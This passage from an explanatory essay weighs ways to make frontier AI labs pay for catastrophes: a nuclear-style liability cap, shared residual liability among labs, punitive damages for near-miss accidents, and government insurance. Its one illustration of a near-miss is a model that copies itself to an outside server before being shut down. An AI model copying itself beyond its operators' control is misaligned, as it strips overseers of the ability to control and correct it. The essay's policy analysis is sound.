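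Later amendments replaced most of the government's money with industry funds. Since January 2024, the operator of each large plant has had to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 percent for legal costs if necessary. They pay in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor per year. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and the operators' contributions together provide roughly $16 billion.

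Liability generally stops at that amount. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to consider what else to do, but victims have no guarantee of full payment. No accident under this system has caused damage that large. After Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

The act also concentrates responsibility on the operator. The operator's insurance covers anyone liable for an accident, including the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator. Concentrating responsibility lets one insurer inspect the plant and handle every claim, and suppliers don't need their own cover. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more for those with worse ratings.

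But the act protects suppliers by design, and General Electric and Westinghouse lobbied for that protection before they agreed to build reactors. A cloud partner that rents computers to a lab is in a similar position to those suppliers. If Congress copied the act for AI, the lab's insurance would pay any damages a court awarded against Amazon or Microsoft. The Adams estate could still be compensated, but Microsoft would risk much less from an allegation that it approved a dangerous release. Trout wants developers alone to be liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, and notes that channelling liability this way could lower premiums by concentrating the coverage insurers can offer.

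The act also removes much of the operator's reason to be careful. If a plant with one reactor causes a $16 billion accident, its operator contributes about $166 million, the same as the operator of every other reactor. The prospect of losing an expensive plant still gives the operator some reason to be careful, but the law relies heavily on federal inspectors to keep reactors safe. No regulator has comparable power over American AI labs, so copying the nuclear cap without the inspectors could make labs less careful than they are now.

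The amounts are also too small. A $16 billion cap would give the victims in the running example less than the $20 billion they could already collect from the lab. It would also be harder to show who caused the harm than after a nuclear accident. The blogger aashishreddy notes that radiation can be traced to a reactor, whereas a model might contribute only one of several steps towards a biological attack.

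### Making the other labs pay

Friedman borrows the idea of industry contributions but not the cap. Under shared residual liability, if a lab caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, the other frontier AI firms would have to cover the rest. American states already require something similar of insurers, which must contribute when one of them fails and leaves claims unpaid.

In Friedman's simplest version, the other firms pay only after the responsible lab has run out of money. The lab with $20 billion still loses everything, so it has no less reason to be careful than before. But Friedman worries that this might destroy a lab on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. The law could instead make the other firms pay earlier and treat their contributions as a loan to the responsible lab.

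In the simplest version, the lab's rivals have to bring about any improvement in its care. Suppose four of them would each owe a quarter of the $80 billion shortfall. If the lab raised its spending on care from $184 million to $265 million, the chance of disaster would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 percent, saving each rival $40 million in expected payments. The extra care would cost the lab about $40.5 million after subtracting the reduction in its own expected damages. Any two rivals could pay for the improvement and come out ahead, but one alone could not quite do so, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

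Friedman suggests the firms could overcome this by signing safety agreements, accepting outside audits and sharing tools for controlling their models. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite being competitors. Congress might have to exempt these agreements from competition law.

After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators began monitoring each other through an institute they set up to inspect and grade their plants. This is an encouraging precedent for AI labs, but the operators mostly sold electricity in different regions and had few secrets to protect from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show each other an unreleased model.

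Another weakness is the formula for setting each firm's share. Friedman wants riskier firms to pay more, and suggests measuring risk by computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but they reflect a firm's size better than the care it takes. A lab that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before, just as the cyber insurance customers' security spending did not lower their premiums.

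Friedman doesn't discuss whether cloud partners would be members. Google would almost certainly be a member because it develops Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, so their membership would depend on how the law defined the frontier. None of them would have to join merely because they owned part of a lab or rented computers to one.

A legislature could change that by counting revenue from reselling AI models. If the hypothetical lab's partner joined on those terms and was assigned a fifth of the total, it would owe $16 billion of the $80 billion. That is more than the $11.8 billion it would owe as a 14.7 percent shareholder under pro rata liability, and selling its shares in the lab would not reduce the bill.

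### Risks that nobody will insure

An AI disaster may cause more damage than the labs and their insurers could pay for together. Weil proposed in Noema that courts make companies pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that the money is collected while the lab can still pay.

Suppose that for every disaster there are ten warning accidents with the same causes, such as a model that copies itself to an outside server but does only $1 million of damage before somebody shuts it down. If courts add $8 billion in punitive damages to each warning accident, the lab's expected payments rise by as much as if it could pay the missing $80 billion after a disaster. It will then spend the efficient $265 million on care, even though it has only $20 billion. A cloud partner that owns 14.7 percent of the lab would lose about $1.2 billion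 on its shares with each $8 billion award, so it would also have a reason to worry about warning accidents.

In practice courts would rarely award such sums. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be 8,000 times. Courts may consider the harm that could have happened as well as the harm that did, which helps Weil's argument. But a jury would still have to guess how many warning accidents there are for every disaster, and nobody knows. The plan also fails if the disaster comes without a warning accident first.

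The government could also act as insurer of last resort, as Trout has proposed, and charge labs a premium to cover disasters too large for private insurers. In the running example, private insurers might cover $20 billion and the government the last $60 billion. If both based their premiums on the lab's precautions, the lab would spend $265 million on precautions and the government would charge it a $30 million premium, which could fund safety research.

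If a lab's AI caused a large disaster today, the government would probably help the victims without having charged the lab anything. If the government charged a premium, the lab would at least pay towards the risk. But the government would have as much trouble as private insurers judging how careful a lab is, and the labs would lobby for low premiums.

Existing public schemes mostly don't try to charge companies according to their risk. The federal programme for terrorism insurance, which Congress created after September 11, shares insurers' losses from a major attack but charges them no premium in advance. A fund for oil spills has drawn most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout thinks a fund of this kind makes sense only alongside strict regulation. It can still be a good way to pay victims, because lawsuits are expensive.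 A 2002 survey that Shavell cites found that victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid.

### What lawmakers have proposed

American lawmakers have focused more on safety rules and liability than on insurance. Published summaries of the main federal proposals of late 2026, the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the CLAIM Act, mention no requirement for labs to hold insurance or minimum capital. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on reporting instead. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

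In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's later proposals did not include an insurance mandate, and the new Product Liability Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance.

Driverless cars are an exception. California requires a company that tests them on public roads to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own money. This requirement suits car crashes, which are common enough for insurers to price and rarely cause more than $5 million in damages. The rule ensures that victims get paid, but because a company can use its own money, no outside insurer has to check whether the cars are safe.
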